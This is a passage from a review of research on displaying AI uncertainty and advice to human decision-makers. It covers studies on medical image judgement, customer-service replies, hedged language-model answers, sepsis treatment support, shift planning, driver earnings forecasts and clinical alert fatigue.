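Researchers who study how people understand statistics often recommend frequencies such as "72 out of 100" instead of percentages. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. After learning the warning signs, participants judged whether each of 15 images showed cancer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of them. Participants saw its answer alone, with its original confidence as a percentage, or with its calibrated confidence as either a percentage or a frequency.

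When people disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. In the other groups, switching had no clear relationship to the AI's confidence. The frequencies also seemed to prevent false reassurance. When the AI agreed with people's wrong answers, those who saw no confidence information became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident.

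But people in every group often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one:

| Confidence display | Times people first disagreed with wrong advice | Times they then switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Original percentage | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 23 | 14 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 21 | 12 (57%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance. One reason frequencies didn't help may be that the AI was confident when it was wrong. Half of the 86 disagreements in the table concerned a single image of a cancer, which the AI called benign with an original confidence of 94%, compared with its average of 88%. Anyone who relied on the AI more when it was more confident would have been especially likely to accept that mistake. A clearer format can help people follow a confidence estimate but can't make the estimate better at identifying errors.

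The frequency display also added information. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, it stated that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The percentage display gave only the 72%. The second number may have helped people, or made them more cautious because 51 out of 100 sounds like even odds. They didn't rate the frequencies as easier to understand. A plainer sentence, such as "about 72 of 100 images like this are benign", might have had a different effect.

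The experiment had about a dozen people in each group, so it gives only weak evidence that frequencies are better. It gives a stronger reason not to assume that calibrating a percentage is enough to change what people do.

### Decimals and traffic lights

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with colours. The 104 participants, about half of them students, acted as support staff for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten customer emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies and the participant chose one. Some participants saw a decimal beside each reply, while others saw a traffic light.

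The AI ranked the right reply second for two of the emails, and the two displays had opposite effects on them:

| AI's first choice (wrong) | AI's second choice (right) | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

In the first row, the red light may have led people to dismiss the right reply. In the second, the matching yellow lights gave them no reason to prefer either reply, so they had to compare what the replies said. One reply always had the higher decimal, and choosing 0.57 over 0.43 would be sensible for someone who trusted the numbers and couldn't decide from the email. The 66% therefore doesn't show that people misunderstood the decimals.

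Across all ten emails, people were right 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with traffic lights. People with decimals also did better on a third email, a result Markus and colleagues couldn't explain. None of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, and the order of the emails was fixed, so the colour explanation is plausible but unproven.

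The traffic lights didn't make the work feel easier. Participants rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with the lights and 27 with the decimals, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing between two options with yellow lights may take longer than choosing between two with different numbers, because the person has to break the tie. Every participant saw one of the two displays, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either was better than a plain ranking.

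### The cost of categories

A threshold can make nearly equal options look different. If replies below 0.30 got a red light, those at 0.29 and 0.31 would have different colours, although they are practically tied. Replies at 0.31 and 0.79 could both be yellow.

Uncertainty flags have the same problem. If the cut-off is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the models' predictions, options at 10.1 and 40 points get the same flag. Designers can reduce the problem by printing the number beside the flag. People can then use the flag to find doubtful options and the number to compare them.

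Verbal labels are categories too, but each reader decides where they begin and end. Fernandes and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret the same expression of uncertainty differently, and that its meaning can change with context. Suppose a screen described option B as "likely to succeed". If B and C are equally safe, someone who takes "likely" to mean 65% should choose C, which has a 74% success rate, while someone who takes it to mean 90% should choose B. Writing "Likely (85%)" avoids this problem but makes the label slightly longer.

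### "I'm not sure, but..."

Words have one clear advantage for language models, which can express doubt in the answer itself, where people are unlikely to miss it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of wording this doubt in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, and all could use any other sources they liked. The researchers had adapted the search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, from ones that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023.

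Two groups saw an expression of doubt in half of the answers. The wording was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
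| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", had smaller effects in the same directions, which could have been due to chance. However, agreement and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

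The two groups may have become more accurate in different ways. Impersonal hedges made people more selective. That group agreed with 84.7% of the answers without a hedge and 70.9% of those with one. In the first-person group, the gap was smaller (79.5% versus 73.4%) and could have been due to chance. The first-person group seems to have become more suspicious of the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in this group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

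General suspicion was useful because the AI was right only half the time, and people did better without it. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm. The last column below assumes that the AI is right 90% of the time and that people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment:

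| Answer | Person correct when AI was right | Person correct when AI was wrong | Person correct if AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 87% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 85% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 89% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 80% |

Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers would avoid most of this drawback, but Kim and colleagues note that the hedges language models produce on their own are often poorly calibrated.

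The wording also affected the reasons people gave for the AI's uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned a hard question or conflicting sources. A developer who wants to tell people that the model lacks knowledge may therefore do better with first-person wording, although the first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

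### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't tell the reader which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of being more or less specific. They gave 192 people in the US, nearly all with degrees and none with medical jobs, eight yes-or-no medical questions and answers from GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Four of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, with one of these displays:

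- no uncertainty information
- token marks, which shaded words in darker red the less probable the model had found them
- relation marks, which set out the arguments for and against the answer in a diagram, with an uncertainty percentage for each
- a bar showing one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer

| Display | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
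|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Token marks | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Relation marks | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole-answer bar | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Token marks raised agreement with the AI, though a warning should lower it when half of the answers are wrong. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

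Relation marks didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they reduced checking. With the marks, people clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people relied on the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. This is risky because the same model wrote the arguments and estimated their uncertainty, so the diagram could present a mistaken argument as fairly certain. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, people in the first-person group reported searching the internet more often when an answer had a hedge.

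The relation marks also gave people more to read. Someone who has just studied the arguments for and against an answer may see less need to open a link, whether or not the arguments come with percentages. The three displays differed in how specific they were, how they looked and how the researchers obtained the uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and display. But these differences mean that the results apply to these three designs, and other ways of marking words or arguments could work differently.

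People were divided about the token marks. Some used the shading to find words to check, while others called it "visual noise".

### When unmarked text looks verified

Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer also affects how readers judge the rest. A reader who sees two red phrases in a paragraph may assume that the system checked the other phrases and found them sound, but a false statement in familiar wording may not be highlighted. Readers may likewise assume that Option B was checked and found safe because it has no risk flag.

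Marks can lead to this mistake even when they are informative. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, four of them false, and the system marks five statements, two of which are false. A marked statement has a 40% chance of being false, compared with 13% for an unmarked one. A reader who checks only the marked statements will miss two of the four false ones.

| Statements the reader would have checked without marks | False statements found without marks, on average | False statements found by checking only the marked ones |
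|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 |

The marks help a hurried reader, who finds twice as many errors with the same effort. They harm a careful reader who stops after five checks because of them, although that reader saves time.

The evidence that people think this way is indirect. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret the higher agreement with token marks as "local reassurance", but they didn't ask people what they believed about the unshaded words. In Kim's experiment, people in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the answers that had no hedge, slightly more than the 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group agreed with slightly fewer, 79.5%. The researchers didn't test either difference. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments on computer code and web search in which highlighting uncertain parts showed promise, particularly when the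 uncertainty estimates were well calibrated.

A more direct test would show two groups the same unmarked statement, one group in an answer that marks other statements and the other in an answer with no marks, and compare how many people in each group check it. Until someone runs that test, a cautious designer could use three labels instead of two: "doubtful", "checked against a source" and "not checked". Most of a typical answer would then be labelled "not checked", so readers could no longer mistake it for text that had been checked.

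## What happens when several kinds of information are shown together?

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested a screen similar to one that would show all three flags. For a patient with sepsis, it ranked five treatments by predicted value and coloured each by how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. The predictions came from a retrained version of the AI Clinician, the sepsis model described earlier.

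A clinician could read the colours as a sign of how much colleagues seem to trust a treatment, and also of how many records its predicted value is based on. Rare treatments have fewer records, so their colour was something like an uncertainty flag. But the colours didn't show how the earlier patients had fared, so they weren't past-success flags, and the chart had no separate mark for danger.

### Four displays in a fixed order

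The participants were 24 intensive-care clinicians from one US hospital system: 15 senior physicians, three doctors in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each made decisions about four real patients from past records, thinking aloud on a video call. They chose whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the patient's fluids and vasopressors. The display changed with each patient, always in this order:

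1. the patient's data, with no AI
2. the data and the AI's recommended doses, in text
3. the same, with a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to how the model had classified the patient
4. the data and recommended doses, with the ranked and coloured chart of five treatments

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.8 points more useful and 1.1 points better for their confidence with the chart of measurements than with text alone. The ranked chart's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the other AI displays. However, clinicians found the cases 1.1 points harder with the ranked chart than with no AI, perhaps because they had more to consider.

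Seeing the AI's advice changed the clinicians' decisions little. They matched the AI on both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time with each of the three AI displays, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. There were only 24 decisions per display, so this is about ten matches instead of eight.

Sivaraman and colleagues also compared the decisions with what most senior physicians had chosen without AI. Agreement with that majority fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions that departed from the majority, only six matched the AI completely, which suggests that clinicians were combining the advice with their own plans. But for two of the four patients, the AI had recommended what the majority chose, so any decision that departed from the majority also departed from the AI. This partly explains why so few decisions matched.

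The fixed order makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. The ranked chart always came last, when clinicians were most used to the tool and perhaps most tired, and either could have affected their ratings. The chart also introduced predicted values and colleagues' choices together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients, so if the AI did sway some decisions, we can't tell whether it improved them.

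### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and relying

What the clinicians said as they worked was more informative than the counts. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan for every patient |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of the advice and changed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice or overrode it, depending on the patient |
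| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice for every patient |

In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, the negotiators accepted its advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both. Some agreed with a treatment but chose their own dose, and others delayed part of the advice. One planned to give fluids first and add vasopressors a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. Negotiators gave the AI an average usefulness rating of 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 from everyone else.

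A sepsis plan combines fluids and vasopressors, and a risk flag on the whole plan doesn't show which treatment is dangerous. A clinician who wants to keep the fluids and drop the vasopressors would need a flag on each. Researchers who count only whether people followed the advice would miss most of what the negotiators did.

Clinicians disagreed about how useful it was to know what their colleagues had done. One wanted to restart vasopressors, saw that few others would have, and gave fluids instead. Another said, "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." One of the two who always accepted part of the advice took a high score to mean that patients given that treatment had done better, but the score is a model's prediction, not a record of past outcomes.

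When the AI disagreed with the seven clinicians who ignored it, several doubted their decisions, though not enough to change them. Seniority didn't explain who ignored the AI, since two of the seven weren't senior physicians and both of the clinicians who relied on it were.

Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, the next step would be to raise the patient's legs, which temporarily sends more blood to the heart, and examine the patient with ultrasound. Checks like these make an uncertainty flag valuable, but the experiment gave clinicians no way to do them.

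A 2026 study by the same group, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, examined more kinds of information in sepsis decisions. Showing what other clinicians had done, especially when most had agreed, led many participants to second-guess their first choice. Participants who were already open to other plans used the differences in risk to compare them. Seeing other clinicians' choices may therefore first help people reconsider a plan, and seeing differences in risk may then help them choose another. The study didn't measure whether the final decisions were better.

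### A good average record that hides the hard cases

The group's follow-up, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did measure the quality of decisions. It used a newer model that works much like a past-success flag. The model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's current condition, groups them by which of 12 treatments was used, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

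One hundred cases across 12 treatments is an average of about eight per treatment, and rare treatments have fewer, so one of them could easily have the lowest death rate by chance.

The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients it hadn't learned from, using off-policy evaluation, the method described earlier for estimating how a different policy would have done. They scored each survival as 15 and each death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in the patient's condition along the way:

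| Patients | AI's estimated value minus clinicians' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | 1.2 to 4.6 |
| Very different treatments all seemed reasonable | −1.4 | −4.2 to 1.8 |
| Many treatments seemed reasonable | −1.7 | −5.0 to 3.7 |
| Abnormal results in many body systems | −3.0 | −6.2 to 1.4 |
| High illness-severity score | 2.4 | −1.3 to 5.4 |

The AI's recommendations did better than the clinicians' own decisions on average, but the advantage seemed to disappear in complex cases. It was significantly smaller among patients with many abnormal results, and among those whose reasonable treatment options were very different, than among other patients. Severe illness alone made no such difference. The intervals for the complex groups include zero, so the test doesn't show that the AI did worse than the clinicians there.

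Doctors probably need advice least when guidelines already settle what to do. A screen that showed only the model's good average record would therefore encourage them to trust the model in the cases where it helps them least.

### A recommendation, a shortlist or a warning

The second part of the follow-up was a randomised experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, 92% of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each made decisions about four to six complex cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. They had no AI advice for one case, chosen at random. For the others, each physician saw one type of advice:

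- **Recommended Treatment** showed the one treatment with the lowest death rate among similar patients.
- **Options to Consider** showed the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death.
- **Options to Avoid** showed the one to three treatments with the highest.

The last type is similar to a risk flag. The main difference is that it always marked at least one treatment, while a risk flag appears only when the danger exceeds a limit.

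Five experienced intensive-care physicians, who didn't see the AI's advice, had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A plan was "optimal" if it had the highest rating for its case. Each case had between one and four optimal plans, and in some cases the highest rating was only 5. The standard is therefore expert opinion, since nobody could observe how the patients would have fared.

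| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The last column comes from a simulation. The 31.8% for the single recommendation is about what we would expect if the AI had picked an optimal plan in two of the six cases.

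Physicians who saw a recommendation scored 56.3%, while the recommendations alone scored 31.8%. Physicians with no advice already scored 47.1%, so only about nine points of that gap might be a benefit from the AI, and those could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). None of the three types of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice.

The clearest result is that physicians made better decisions with a recommendation than with a list of options to avoid, though the strength of the evidence depends somewhat on the analysis. The researchers had planned to compare the panel's full ratings, but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it was easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the recommendation still did better than the warnings, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

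The warnings changed physicians' decisions mainly when the list wrongly included a good treatment. In those cases, the share who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. When the warnings were correct, physicians chose a listed treatment 5.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% without advice, because they already avoided almost all the bad options.

Any risk flag could lead experts to reject a good option when the warning is false, and they seldom need the correct warnings. Novices might benefit more, because they would probably choose more of the dangerous options without a warning. The physicians didn't much like the warnings, and 23 wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

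The lists in Options to Consider sometimes contained very different treatments, and one physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without advice, and the shift towards the lists was similar whether the advice was good or poor.

### Moving part of the way

The researchers think the recommendation did better because physicians adapted it. In an unplanned analysis, they looked at how often physicians chose an adjacent plan, one that matched the advice on either fluids or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other.

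| Quality of recommendation | Adjacent plan chosen without AI | Adjacent plan chosen with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

They conclude that physicians recognised weak advice and improved it, which looks like the negotiation in the earlier study. Some of the physicians' reports support this, since those who saw a recommendation were more likely to say that the AI had made them second-guess their plan.

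But the same figures could arise if every physician simply moved one step towards the recommendation without judging its quality. When the recommendation was good, about half would have started one step away and landed on it. When it was poor, most would have started further away and stopped at an adjacent plan. The share choosing exactly what the AI recommended also rose by similar amounts for good and poor advice, which fits this explanation.

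Stopping one step short of the AI's recommendation happened to work well because, when the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. If the AI had recommended a large dose for a patient who needed none, moving towards its advice would have made the plan worse. With only six cases, we can't tell how often a poor recommendation is close enough to a good plan for this habit to help.

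The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the types of advice appear together, because no physician saw more than one. A recommendation might work better with a warning beside it, or the warning might only give physicians more to read. The researchers suggest showing the recommendation first and letting physicians open further options if they want them, but they didn't test this.

### Evidence for and against each option

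Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision-support systems often shouldn't recommend anything. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

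Miller argues that a recommendation tends to fix people's attention on one option. An explanation makes this worse if it only defends the system's choice, because someone who disagrees learns nothing about the option they prefer. He draws on Gary Klein's research, in which experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each one. A system that supplied this evidence would fit the way experts already work, without giving them a recommendation to follow blindly.

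The three flags could be part of such a system. For the options in this report's running example, it might show:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% estimated success, with 400 similar cases | 6% chance of severe harm |
| B | 85% estimated success, the highest of the three | Only four similar cases; estimates range from 55% to 97% |
| C | 666 successes in 900 similar cases; 1% chance of severe harm | 234 cases didn't succeed; the successes may have had other causes |

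With this table, unlike with a ranking, someone who prefers B can see a reason to check it, and someone who prefers C can see a reason to ask how the 900 cases were chosen. The table also takes longer to read than a ranking, and readers still have to decide how much a 6% chance of severe harm should count.

The sepsis follow-up doesn't test Miller's proposal, although two of its displays, Options to Consider and Options to Avoid, were less prescriptive than a recommendation. Both listed treatments chosen by predicted risk of death. Neither gave the case for and against each treatment, and physicians couldn't propose a plan and ask for evidence about it. Physicians also took a median of 106 seconds per decision, whereas Miller intends his approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore.

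The follow-up does count against the weaker idea that removing the single recommendation is enough to make people think for themselves. Physicians who saw a shortlist did no better than unaided ones, and they had trouble telling good lists from bad. Physicians reconsidered most often when they saw a single recommendation, the display expected to fix their attention most firmly. A defense of Miller's approach therefore has to show that the evidence itself helps.

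Showing evidence for and against an option may not always help. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a diagram that set out arguments for and against an AI's medical answer. People were no more accurate with it and did less checking of their own. The diagram still came with an answer, though, so it wasn't quite what Miller proposes. A model that has misjudged an option may also produce misleading evidence about it.

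People may like Prudence more when they hear about it in a talk than when they use it at work. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think before accepting advice, such as having them decide before seeing it. These slightly reduced over-reliance, but they didn't significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. The same could happen to a system that makes people gather and weigh the evidence themselves, especially on a busy ward.

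### Signals that agree

When several signals point the same way, people may treat each one as further proof. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, shows how this can go wrong. It is also better suited than the sepsis studies to separating the effects of different kinds of information, because the researchers tested each addition both alone and together. These are the shares of correct judgements:

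| What people saw | Without written explanations | With written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall verdict | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall verdict and separate verdicts on photographs and specifications | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, which was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test. Separate verdicts raised it by an average of 2.2 points, which was not significant. Together they raised it by 5.1 points, somewhat more than the sum of the gains each produced alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

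The gain, as described earlier, came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. The next table shows how much the effect of the separate verdicts depended on whether they matched:

| Separate verdicts | Right advice followed: hidden | Right advice followed: shown | Wrong advice overridden: hidden | Wrong advice overridden: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
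| Disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who saw two matching verdicts caught a quarter of the AI's mistakes, compared with more than a third when those verdicts were hidden. Conflicting verdicts, which the researchers had expected to work as a warning, made almost no difference. The display didn't explain what a conflict meant, so people may not have known how to respond.

The same language model, GPT-5.1, judged the photographs and the specifications in separate queries, so the two verdicts could easily share its mistakes. Two human experts who had trained together would have a similar problem, but people may notice it more easily in humans.

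Flags on the same option can mislead in this way too. Option C has a past-success flag, no risk flag and no uncertainty flag, which looks like three separate points in its favour. But all three depend on the same 900 records, so they could all mislead if those records left out how ill the patients were. A designer could note beside the flags that they come from the same records, although these experiments did not test whether people would take such a note into account.

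Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't reassure people. This would help only if conflict predicted errors and people understood it as a warning, but their own participants didn't respond to conflict. People might also learn that the verdicts agree whenever they aren't shown, and be reassured anyway.

### Ranges on a staffing forecast

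The examples so far concern advice about one patient or one car. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied people who plan shifts on hospital wards. The prototype predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. It showed a 95% range around the forecasts and highlighted days with too many or too few nurses. It also suggested changes to individual shifts, such as giving a nurse a day off, with a short reason for each. The planner could accept or decline each change.

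Nurses and shift planners tried several versions while thinking aloud and wearing eye-tracking glasses. They often misunderstood the ranges and were less confident in their decisions when ranges were shown. They liked the explanations, but these didn't significantly affect their confidence or how much of the advice they accepted.

A range could confuse a planner. Suppose the forecast for a night shift is six nurses, with a range of four to eight. The planner might think any number from four to eight would be enough, when the range means the ward could need as many as eight. Someone who understands this still has to decide whether to schedule six nurses or pay for a seventh. That depends on how much worse it is to be one nurse short than to have one too many, which the forecast doesn't show.

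Lower confidence can be a good result. A planner who was sure that six nurses would be enough should become less sure after learning that the ward might need eight. But when people misread the range, their confidence may fall because they are confused, and they may then ignore a useful forecast. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which seeing uncertainty prompted 17 members of the public to think more carefully about house prices. They estimated one price at a time, whereas a shift planner has to read ranges for many shifts and fit a rota around them.

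The researchers drew the ranges by hand to suit the study's tasks. The results are therefore about how people understood the display, and can't show whether ranges from a real forecasting model would lead to better rotas.

The prototype also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. This can help a planner judge how reliable the tool is in general, but it doesn't explain what "four to eight nurses" means for next Tuesday night. A sentence beside the range, such as "plan for six, but you may need up to eight", would address that misunderstanding more directly.

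## Do the effects last in daily use?

Most experiments so far tested people in a single session, with no other work to do besides using the display. A doctor at work may see the same kind of flag hundreds of times, often in the middle of other work, and is accountable for the result. Few systems in everyday use show uncertainty flags, so most evidence about daily use concerns warnings.

### What clinical tools show their users

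Reviewers who searched the medical literature up to March 2024 found 130 clinical decision-support tools that were in use, had been tested in practice or were available to the public. Ninety expressed some uncertainty about the patient, but 68 gave only a single probability, such as a 70% risk. Six used frequencies, and another six put a confidence interval around a probability or score. A doctor using almost any of these tools couldn't tell whether an 85% estimate was based on four similar cases, like option B's, or on 900.

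Fifty-one tools sorted patients into risk levels. Only 35 of the papers on tools that classified patients explained how the tool assigned the class, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off. One tool labelled any probability below 50% "low risk", so even a patient with a 49% chance of a serious event would be called low risk.

Even a probability on its own can be hard to interpret. One public tool gives a percentage for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. A result of 31% could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep.

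Developers measured the effect of expressing uncertainty for only one of the 130 tools. They tested whether an "unsure" category reduced the number of missed cases, but not whether it helped doctors make better choices.

### A week of earnings forecasts

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested displays of uncertainty on people doing their own jobs. They recruited 51 drivers who carried passengers or delivered goods through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A scheduling tool used the earnings of other drivers in the same city to estimate how much each driver would earn in every hour of the week, and it highlighted the best hours to work. The drivers used the tool on seven days and were free to ignore it.

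Each driver saw one of four displays. The ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. The hedged version described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

| Display | Trust before first use (out of 5) | Estimated chance of still relying on the tool after a disappointing day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly and hourly averages | 3.3 | 32% |
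| Daily and hourly averages | 3.6 | 60% |
| Weekly and hourly averages with ranges | 4.2 | 50% |
| The same ranges with hedged wording | 3.4 | 59% |

Drivers who saw ranges started with significantly more trust in the tool than those who saw only weekly and hourly averages, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's possible errors visible. The difference was no longer significant in the daily surveys, and after a week the two groups trusted the tool about equally. Hedged wording removed even the initial difference.

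The drivers' experience with the tool mattered as well as its design. Drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool after a day when they felt their earnings had at least matched its estimate. They also trusted it more on those days, by about 0.4 points at the start of the week, but this gap had almost closed by the fourth or fifth day. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the week.

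It is hard to judge a range by experience, because earnings will sometimes fall outside even an accurate one. If 80% of hourly earnings fall inside the range and each hour is independent, a driver who works five hours has about a two-in-three chance of at least one hour outside it. Drivers may also disbelieve the range. Three of the four interviewees who had seen ranges focused particularly on the optimistic figure. One of them lost trust partly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low, although a tenth of past earnings had been even lower.

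These results are fragile. Each display had about a dozen drivers, and none of the differences between displays would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days. Those who disliked the tool may have dropped out, which would raise average trust among those who stayed. Dropping out also affected the measure of reliance, because drivers counted as relying on the tool only if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey.

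The experiment also didn't test whether the drivers chose better hours. A driver could trust the tool and use it every day without earning more. One interviewee reported earning 20% to 30% more, but without a comparison we can't tell whether the tool was responsible.

### Alerts that people learn to ignore

Prescribing software in many hospitals interrupts a doctor who orders a drug that could harm the patient, for example because of a recorded allergy. These alerts are the closest widely used equivalent of a risk flag, since they mark an option while the doctor is choosing it. Doctors override most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports override rates of 49% to 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two university hospitals where doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93%.

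Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. It can spread, so that doctors who have tired of allergy alerts also respond less to drug interaction warnings. The allergy review cites research at two large academic medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The share of alerts doctors accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. These figures can't show whether the doctors had become less attentive or the alerts less useful.

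Clinicians may ignore alerts partly because of cognitive overload, which means having too much information and too little time. They may also have learned from false alarms that an alert seldom matters. The remedy depends on the cause, because a quieter shift might help an overloaded doctor but probably wouldn't help one who has stopped believing the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians dismiss a correct alert without considering it.

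The false-alarm calculation earlier in the report shows why so many alerts are wrong when danger is rare. Repetition makes this worse. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* lists low relevance and inadequate content among the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts, and links low acceptance to repeated inappropriate alerts. For example, if a patient's allergy record is out of date, the software will warn every doctor who prescribes the drug until somebody corrects it.

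Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review whether overrides were appropriate as well as how common they were. If 90 of 100 alerts are false, a doctor who overrides only those 90 makes no mistakes, but has the same override rate as a doctor who overrides 90 at random.

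Doctors may also get too little feedback to learn the difference. Suppose overriding an alert harms one patient in 100. A doctor who overrides it 50 times has about a 60% chance of harming nobody and could reasonably conclude that the alert is useless. Even if an override does harm a patient, the harm may appear days later, when another doctor is in charge. The gig drivers, by contrast, could compare the tool's estimates with their earnings every evening.

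### Warnings that require a response

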